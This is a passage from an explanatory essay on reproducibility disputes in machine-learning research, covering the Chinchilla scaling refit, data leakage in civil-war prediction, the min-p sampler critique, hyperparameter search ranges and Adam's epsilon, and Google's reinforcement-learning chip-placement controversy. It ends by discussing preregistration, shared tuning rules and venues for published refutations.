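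More than 150 runs were missing from the recovered data, so it was still unclear whether the data were good enough. Hoffmann's team resolved this by confirming, as Besiroglu and colleagues report, that they had mistakenly averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging made every improvement in the fit look hundreds of times smaller, so the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. The same mistake explains the narrow interval, because the team had estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, and each refit also stopped almost where it started.

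Outsiders could therefore show from a figure that the fit was wrong, but only people with the original code could confirm why. A table of the runs would have made the reanalysis easier and more exact. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered 115 points from a different figure that plots the loss on an axis, where it can be read more precisely than from colour. Its interval around an exponent of about 0.50 was also wide, so errors in reading the dots don't explain the uncertainty.

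The correction strengthened Hoffmann's main conclusion, because all three methods now support it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that this conclusion holds up when the analysis is perturbed in various ways. The formula may still not be the best one, since *Skaling* (2026) proposes another that more accurately predicts the losses in a separate collection of runs.

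### Predicting civil wars

Many political science researchers believed that complex machine-learning models predicted civil war far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of factors, such as a country's income and population, into a probability. For *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who had objected to the withdrawal of Codex, examined the code and data of four papers that supported this belief. All four were from leading journals, and all four had leakage.

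One of the four was a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, who had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Suppose a country's income is missing for a test year in which war broke out. If a program estimates the income from all the rows, including the column that records wars, the estimate will resemble the incomes of other countries at war. A flexible model can then use the estimate to help predict the war. Logistic regression is probably worse at using such information, which would explain why the mistake made complex models look better.

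After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Civil wars are rare, and the confidence intervals for all the models were wide. The corrected results therefore don't prove that the methods are equally good, but they remove the evidence that the complex models have a large advantage.

Finding the problem required reading the code as well as running it. In *In-class Data Analysis Replications* (2023), students reran the 2016 paper's analysis, and all of them matched one of its figures at least qualitatively. However, 44% had trouble reproducing a second figure, which ranked the factors by importance, partly because the paper left out the model's settings and seed. The study also notes mistakes in the paper's cross-validation, but a student could match the first figure without noticing them. Reading the code closely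 enough to see what information reached the model would reveal the mistake, but settling the dispute also required using the data to repeat the comparison properly and see how much the mistake mattered.

Similar mistakes are widespread. The 2023 journal version of Kapoor and Narayanan's paper counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and their running list later reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals come from places where someone looked for errors, so they don't measure the share of papers with leakage.

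### Min-p sampling

The dispute over min-p sampling is only partly settled. A sampler is the rule for picking a language model's next token from the probabilities the model assigns. Basic sampling uses only a temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even, so the text becomes more varied and eventually incoherent. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

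Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p with a total of 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 8% and keeps only the first. When the top token is less likely, the threshold drops and more tokens pass. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p gave better and more varied text, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025.

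The challenge began with a Stanford student who wanted to improve on min-p. After three months, the student felt he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to show, according to Schaeffer's (2025) blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then reviewed the original evidence in a paper with the same title.

Schaeffer and colleagues started with the human ratings, which Nguyen and colleagues had posted online. The original paper compared min-p only with top-p, but a third of the posted scores were for basic sampling, and the paper didn't mention them. After Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out the omission, Nguyen and colleagues added the scores to their results table.

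The paper also said that min-p "consistently" scored higher "across all settings", and supported this with one statistical test on the pooled ratings. The pool included a setting in which top-p kept so few tokens that its stories were nearly identical. Schaeffer and colleagues left that setting out and ran 12 separate tests, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests.

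This refutes the strong claim but doesn't show that min-p has no advantage. Min-p's average was higher in all 12 comparisons, which is consistent with a small benefit, although the comparisons overlap because the same people rated the same min-p stories. Everybody also rated the same three stories for each sampler and setting, so neither side's tests can show whether another three stories would have scored the same.

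For the benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues used Nguyen and colleagues' public notebook to run GSM8K on 18 models at 31 temperatures. A sampler can score highest simply because researchers try more settings for it, so they drew the same number of settings for each sampler and compared the best scores. Min-p did no better than the others. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the prompt format, copied from their notebook, was right only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the runs with the standard format and got nearly the same result, except that min-p now did better than the others on two Gemma models.

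A test in which a language model judged creative writing had a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p. They reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%). Their revised paper gives the higher top-p score, but each score has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so none of these differences means much. The revised paper also lists min-p's best result, 56.5%, and a run with the same settings but a different seed, which scored 52.9%.

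Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, explaining that their search had produced many false positives. Otherwise they kept their conclusions. They defend comparing samplers at a fixed temperature because users often choose a temperature first. Their own results for Mistral 7B, a small language model, on GSM8K show how much depends on this choice:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
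|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% |

Min-p is far better than the other samplers at a temperature of 1.5, but someone who wants correct answers would choose a lower temperature, where the samplers perform about equally. Both teams' findings can therefore be true. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but stress that every sampler produces worse text there. Their comparison seems more useful for mathematics. A fiction writer might reasonably give up some quality for variety, and would need to know whether min-p offers a better trade-off between the two.

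Nguyen and colleagues' second human study could help answer this, but the teams disagree about one of its numbers. The revised paper reports a diversity score of 7.80 out of 10 for min-p's stories in one setting at a temperature of 2, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues say the posted ratings average 5.80. If they are right, the best evidence for a useful exchange disappears. Anyone with the file can check by averaging the ratings.

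The critique has since won an Outstanding Paper Award in the 2026 NeurIPS reproducibility track, according to MLRC.

### When a rerun can decide

A rerun is most likely to settle a dispute when both sides accept the same measure of success. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both wanted the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, so once somebody had explained why their exponents differed, little disagreement remained. The two min-p teams disagree about whether to fix the temperature or tune it, and more runs of either kind won't resolve that. They could still agree to ask a narrower question, such as which sampler's output readers prefer when each sampler uses its best settings.

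Researchers must also be able to change the suspected cause without changing anything else. Porian and colleagues could shorten the warmup and leave the rest of the setup alone. The second min-p study changed the software, the participants, the samplers' settings, the length of the stories, the reading time and the instructions all at once. Min-p's lead at a temperature of 3 became much larger, with a quality score of 5.80 against 1.23 for top-p in one setting. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the software, because the old version applied the temperature after discarding unlikely tokens and the new one applies it before. That is plausible, but changing only the software would have given much better evidence.

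Finally, somebody has to be able to afford the rerun. Refitting a formula or reanalysing ratings costs almost nothing, which is a good reason to publish the result of every run as well as the code. The min-p benchmark runs took about 6,000 GPU-hours, or 250 days on a single A100, and Schaeffer and colleagues could afford only one of the two main benchmarks. Porian and colleagues kept their costs down by using small models. Their largest compute budget was about 23,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so they had to assume that the trend continues at larger scales. This was reasonable because Kaplan's team had also drawn its rule from small models, and the faults Porian's team found were worst at that scale. A rerun on small models may not settle a disagreement about something that appears only in the largest ones.

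## Recognising disagreements that a rerun cannot settle

Two teams can accept every number in each other's papers and still disagree. A 2024 article in *Nature* and several conference papers predicted that AI models would get much worse as developers trained them on the output of earlier models. In the experiments behind this prediction, each new model learned only from the output of the one before it. Critics mixed that output with real data and saw little or no decline. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), some of whom were among the critics, present this as a dispute over assumptions. Rerunning either experiment would give the same result, but it wouldn't show which mixture of data developers will use.

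### What a rerun adds

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argues that running the same code on the same data is the weakest way to confirm a result. He uses the speed of light as an example. In the 1670s, Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on whether the Earth was moving towards or away from Jupiter, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its moons. In 1729, James Bradley found small shifts in the positions of stars that a finite speed of light also explained, and this convinced nearly everyone. Timing Io again in the same way would not have ruled out the rival explanations. Drummond concludes that agreement between two experiments is stronger evidence the more they differ, and that an exact rerun does little except catch fraud.

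A formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* takes from Earp and Trafimow makes the point more precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50 times as likely to be true as false, and a failed reproduction is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One failure lowers the odds to 25 to 1. In the encyclopedia's example, ten failures of varying strength lower them to 0.54 to 1, so the reader thinks the claim is probably false. But if training is deterministic and the setup is identical, rerunning honestly reported code gives the original number whether or not the claim is true. Because that result is equally likely either way, the odds stay at 50 to 1 however often anyone repeats the run.

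A false result can reproduce indefinitely if every experiment shares the same fault. Suppose method A is really 0.5 points worse than method B, but the test script that every team uses gives A an extra point by mistake. Teams will find A ahead by 0.5 points on average. If the standard error of each team's comparison is 0.2 points, more than 99% of teams will wrongly rank A above B.

In 2019, Berna Devezer and colleagues simulated a community of scientists looking for the statistical model that had generated their data. The community could settle on a false model even when its results were reproducible, and true results could fail to reproduce. The simulation does not show how often either happens in machine learning.

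Drummond is right that a successful exact rerun adds little evidence for a claim. He is less convincing when he treats reruns as little more than a policing tool. When a different experiment disagrees with the original, researchers often have to return to the original setup to find the cause, as Porian and colleagues did with Kaplan's. Drummond also doubted that reviewers would ever study an author's scripts carefully. That was reasonable in 2009, but an AI agent can now do a useful part of that work for about a dollar per paper.

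### How to recognise a correct experiment

In 1985 the sociologist Harry Collins described a harder problem, which he called the experimenters' regress. If a second experiment contradicts the first, either the original claim is wrong or the second team didn't carry out the experiment properly. The obvious way to tell whether an experiment was done properly is to check that it gave the correct result, but the two teams disagree about what the correct result is. Collins thought that further experiments can't end a deep controversy, and that the scientists' careers and reputations help decide which side prevails.

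The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reproducibility of Scientific Results* points out a resemblance to the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the equipment, the data and the analysis. If the new classifier loses to the baseline in a second laboratory, the claim may be false, but the cause could also be the learning rate, the photographs or a library, and logic alone can't determine which assumption to give up.

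The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins that scientists can check an experiment without relying on the disputed result, for example by calibrating an instrument on something they already know or ruling out sources of error one at a time. The philosopher Uljana Feest showed how a conflict can also expose an unstated assumption. Her example was the "Mozart effect", a reported improvement in spatial ability after listening to Mozart. When later studies found no improvement, the original researcher answered that the effect applied only to certain spatial tasks, and that the later studies had measured others. Other researchers could then test this narrower claim.

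Franklin's reply works especially well for computer experiments. Collins attributed much of the difficulty to skills that scientists can't fully write down, but released code records most of what the computer did. A second team can run the program on a problem with a known answer, reproduce the baseline before testing the new method, or replace one component at a time. These checks could resolve many of the conflicts between AI agents over ICML papers. They help much less when the teams disagree about what counts as a fair test, because there may be no known answer to calibrate against.

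### Two ranges of learning rates

Suppose two teams compare methods A and B at the learning rates below. Each score is an average over enough seeds that chance hardly affects it.

| Learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| 0.003 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.03 | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.3 | 91.8% | 93.7% |

One team tries only the first four rates and reports that A beats B, 94.0% to 93.0%. The other tries all six and reports that B beats A, 94.6% to 94.0%. Both teams trained deterministically, so anyone with the same setup can repeat either table bit for bit, but running more seeds would only make each team more confident in its own result.

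There is a good argument for the wider range. In the narrow one, B did best at 0.03, the highest rate tested, so a higher rate might be better still. This reasoning doesn't depend on which method anyone expects to win, so it avoids Collins's circle. But A's supporters could answer that most people don't search so thoroughly. Someone who picks one of the six rates at random will get 93.1% on average from A and 92.8% from B. If they try two different rates and keep the better result, the average is about 93.6% for both methods. With three, B is ahead by 94.0% to 93.8%.

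The teams could therefore agree on every score and still recommend different methods, because one assumes a user who can do only one run and the other assumes a user who can do six. Publishing the whole table would help more than arguing over which row is fair.

### Does Adam do worse than older optimizers?

One dispute that a rerun cannot settle concerns Adam, a popular optimizer. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that models trained with Adam and similar adaptive methods did worse on new data than models trained with older optimizers. In 2019, Choi and colleagues argued that such rankings depend heavily on which hyperparameters researchers tune.

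Adam adapts the step size separately for each weight:

step = learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

The constant ε is usually tiny, such as 0.00000001, and most people don't change it. Suppose the square root is 0.01 for one weight and 0.0001 for another. With the usual ε, Adam divides by almost exactly these numbers, so it scales up the second weight's gradient 100 times as much as the first's. With ε set to 1, it divides by 1.01 and 1.0001. Adam then scales all the gradients by nearly the same amount and, with a higher learning rate, behaves almost like an older optimizer with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next).

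In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) reached different conclusions about Adam from one experiment, in which they trained an image network on CIFAR-10. They first followed Wilson's approach, tuning the learning rate and leaving Adam's other settings at their defaults, and Adam did worse than the older methods. When they also tuned ε, all the optimizers performed about equally.

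The second result is less surprising given that the search includes versions of Adam that barely adapt. It refutes the claim that Adam can't match the older methods on this task, but not the same claim about Adam with its default ε, which many people use. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether "Adam" means a formula or the usual way of running it.

The choice of grid values can change which method does better, even when the hyperparameters being tuned stay the same. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a test of two forms of momentum, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, on a small language model, with ten runs for each optimizer and grid. Nesterov did better when the grid of learning rates was 1 and every multiple of 5 up to 40. Heavy Ball did better when the grid was only 10, 20, 30 and 40. The larger grid includes all four of these values, so Nesterov's advantage presumably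 came from a value that the smaller grid skipped.

### Hyperparameter deception

Cooper and colleagues call this problem hyperparameter deception. In their formal account, a comparison consists of a set of search procedures and a rule that turns the resulting logs into a conclusion. They imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, that wants to mislead the reader. It can run any of the searches with any settings and seeds until a time limit t, delete whichever logs it likes, and hand over the rest. If p is the claim that A beats B, the comparison is safe from deception when:

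not (the demon can make the reader believe p within time t, and can also make the reader believe not-p within time t)

The demon stands for everything that an honest team might have done differently, such as copying its grid from another paper, so this matters even when no one is dishonest. Significance tests don't remove the problem, because they measure the variation between runs within one search. Researchers don't pick their search ranges at random, so there is also no obvious way to assign probabilities to searches. Cooper and colleagues therefore use modal logic, the logic of what is possible and what is necessary.

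A careful team concludes that A beats B only if no allowed search within the time limit would have supported the opposite. If both ranges in the learning-rate example are allowed, the team concludes that neither method is better overall. Cooper and colleagues prove that a version of random search can meet this standard, but they don't guarantee that its conclusions are true. Somebody also has to decide which searches to allow, and a committed supporter of B can always propose another. But a written list of searches is easier to discuss than a vague complaint that the other side tuned its method badly.

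### Google's chip-placement method

The longest of these disputes is over a method for arranging the parts of a computer chip. A section of a chip can contain hundreds of large components called macros, such as blocks of memory, and many more small ones. Poor placement makes the wires longer and the signals slower. Google's method uses reinforcement learning to train a network that places the macros one at a time. The network's reward depends on a "proxy cost", a quick estimate that combines wire length, density and congestion, where lower is better.

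In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their method took less than six hours to produce chip layouts at least as good as those of human experts. They also said it beat the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing, an old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts changes for the worse less and less often as it runs.

| Date | What Google released |
|---|---|
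| June 2021 | the paper, without code or data |
| January 2022 | code called Circuit Training, with two components only as compiled programs, and one public test circuit, Ariane |
| August 2024 | a checkpoint pre-trained on 20 blocks of Google's TPUs (its AI chips), under the new name AlphaChip |
| by February 2025 | scripts for pre-training |

Google has kept the TPU blocks secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiments. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing components and tested the method on other circuits. They found that simulated annealing and a commercial program did better (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). A group inside Google had also found that annealing did better, but Google declined to publish the group's paper in 2022, saying the experiments didn't support the conclusions.

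Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for the Google team that the San Diego group hadn't run the Google method. They objected mainly that the group had skipped pre-training, in which the network practises on other circuits. They compared this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. In their own test on Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. They also objected that the group had collected experience with 26 programs instead of 512, used 8 GPUs instead of 16, stopped training too early and tested older chip technologies.

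The group had some reason to skip pre-training. Google's instructions for Ariane said that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's pre-trained ones, and Google hadn't yet released any pre-training scripts. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training only means running the program on several circuits, which the code had always allowed.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then repeated their study in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025), using Google's checkpoint, ten times as many experience collectors, twice the recommended number of training iterations, and circuits in 7-nanometre technology. They also improved the annealing program so that 80 parallel searches periodically copy the best eight layouts. The table gives some of the proxy costs.

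| Circuit | Google's method from scratch | Google's method from its checkpoint | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's version of Ariane (133 macros) | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| Four copies of it joined together (532 macros) | did not converge | 0.707 | 0.693 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nanometres (220 macros) | 1.057 | 0.970 | 0.878 |
| MemPool, 45 nanometres (324 macros) | 1.280 | 1.108 | 1.175 |

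These results support Google's point that pre-training matters, especially on large circuits. They also rebut the suspicion that the group ran the code badly, since it got a lower proxy cost on Ariane than the 0.787 in Google's repository. This comparison is the kind of calibration Franklin had in mind. But annealing still had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine main tests. The group estimated that its BlackParrot run from the checkpoint used 24 times as much computing as annealing.

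The two sides also disagree about which baselines are fair. Goldie and colleagues object to comparisons with commercial software released after their paper, because that software might use their ideas. The San Diego group tested this on one circuit with a 2019 version of the commercial program, which still produced about 13% less wire than Google's method did from the checkpoint. Google says that its method beat two leading commercial programs on most of 20 TPU blocks in its own blind trial in 2020, but that licences forbid it to publish the comparison.

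Researchers also disagree about how to measure success. On MemPool at 45 nanometres, the commercial program had a much worse proxy cost than Google's method (1.581 against 1.108) but used about 9% less wire in the finished layout. Across 30 layouts of another circuit, the proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 (1 would be perfect agreement) with final wire length and less than 0.1 with two measures of timing. Responding to similar figures in the 2023 study, Goldie and colleagues say that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning and that the study covered only layouts with low proxy costs.

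Exact repetition has hardly mattered in this dispute. The group's annealing program gives identical results on different processors, but that doesn't make it a fair baseline. Google's method can succeed in one run and fail in the next on the same machine with the same seed, but several runs are enough to handle this. Missing data, and not only Google's, have mattered much more. Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the processed circuits behind its 2023 results, without success.

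Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Andrew Kahng, the senior member of the San Diego group, co-wrote RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to beat. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) sided with the critics. Goldie and colleagues complain that Markov didn't disclose that he had co-written one of the studies he reviewed, or that he worked for a company that sells competing software. Markov also repeated allegations of misconduct from a lawsuit against Google. The Google team denies these allegations. *Nature* investigated Google's paper and published an addendum in September 2024 instead of a correction. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting".

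On public circuits, the evidence now favours the critics, though more pre-training might still change the results. Google's claim about its own chips is harder to judge. Google has used the method for parts of three generations of TPU, which suggests its engineers find it useful, but outsiders can't tell whether another method would have done better. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said in *Updates Spark Uproar*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people can't say Google's claims are wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

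### Agreeing on the test first

Many of these arguments began after one side had seen a result it disliked. The obvious remedy is to agree on the protocol beforehand, including the data, the computing budget, the tuning and the measure of success. Consulting the other side isn't enough. Google's researchers asked Kahng about the right settings for RePlAce before they published in *Nature*, and Google engineers later answered the San Diego group's questions, but the two sides still argued about whether those engineers had endorsed the 2023 study.

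A joint experiment would go further. Google could run its own method, and the critics could run annealing, on new circuits that neither side had seen. Each side would get the same amount of computing, with pre-training counted separately so that readers could decide how to divide it among circuits. Someone independent would finish the layouts without knowing which method had produced each one. Google's 2020 trial had a similar blind step, in which an engineer ranked anonymous layouts and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. The main difficulty is persuading both sides to take part, since the side with the better reputation has more to lose.

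Preregistration needs no cooperation from opponents. Researchers publish a dated statement of their predictions or plans before they see the data. Marin does something similar when it describes planned experiments on GitHub and publishes a predicted result before a run ends. In the learning-rate example, preregistration would stop a team from trying both ranges and reporting only the one it liked. It wouldn't stop the team from choosing the narrow range in advance, which would still make the test unfair.

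Common tuning rules deal with fairness more directly. In AlgoPerf, a competition for optimizers run by the industry group MLCommons, entrants specify which hyperparameters to search and over what range, but must use the same range for every task. The organisers draw a small number of settings from that range and measure how quickly the optimizer reaches a target score. There is also a category for optimizers that need no manual tuning. Under rules like these, B's supporters would choose a range that included 0.1 and couldn't complain later that someone else had left it out. The limit on settings still favours methods that are easy to tune, so a laboratory able to do a thousand runs might rank the entrants differently.

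When it is too late to agree on a test, critics need somewhere to publish. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new optimizer had beaten only a badly tuned baseline. The researcher said so on Twitter but never wrote a paper, believing nobody would value it. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques, link to these from the original papers, and involve the original authors in the review. In 2009, Drummond suggested that a leading machine-learning journal add a letters section for such arguments.

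A track like this could attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one team that claimed to have broken a defence against manipulated images, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. They propose strict review and several rounds of discussion with the original authors. The new NeurIPS reproducibility track already does part of this job, since it gave an award to their critique of min-p, which challenged the original paper's conclusions as well as its numbers. Reviewers can require each side to state which comparison it means, even though they can't make the two sides agree on which comparison is fair.
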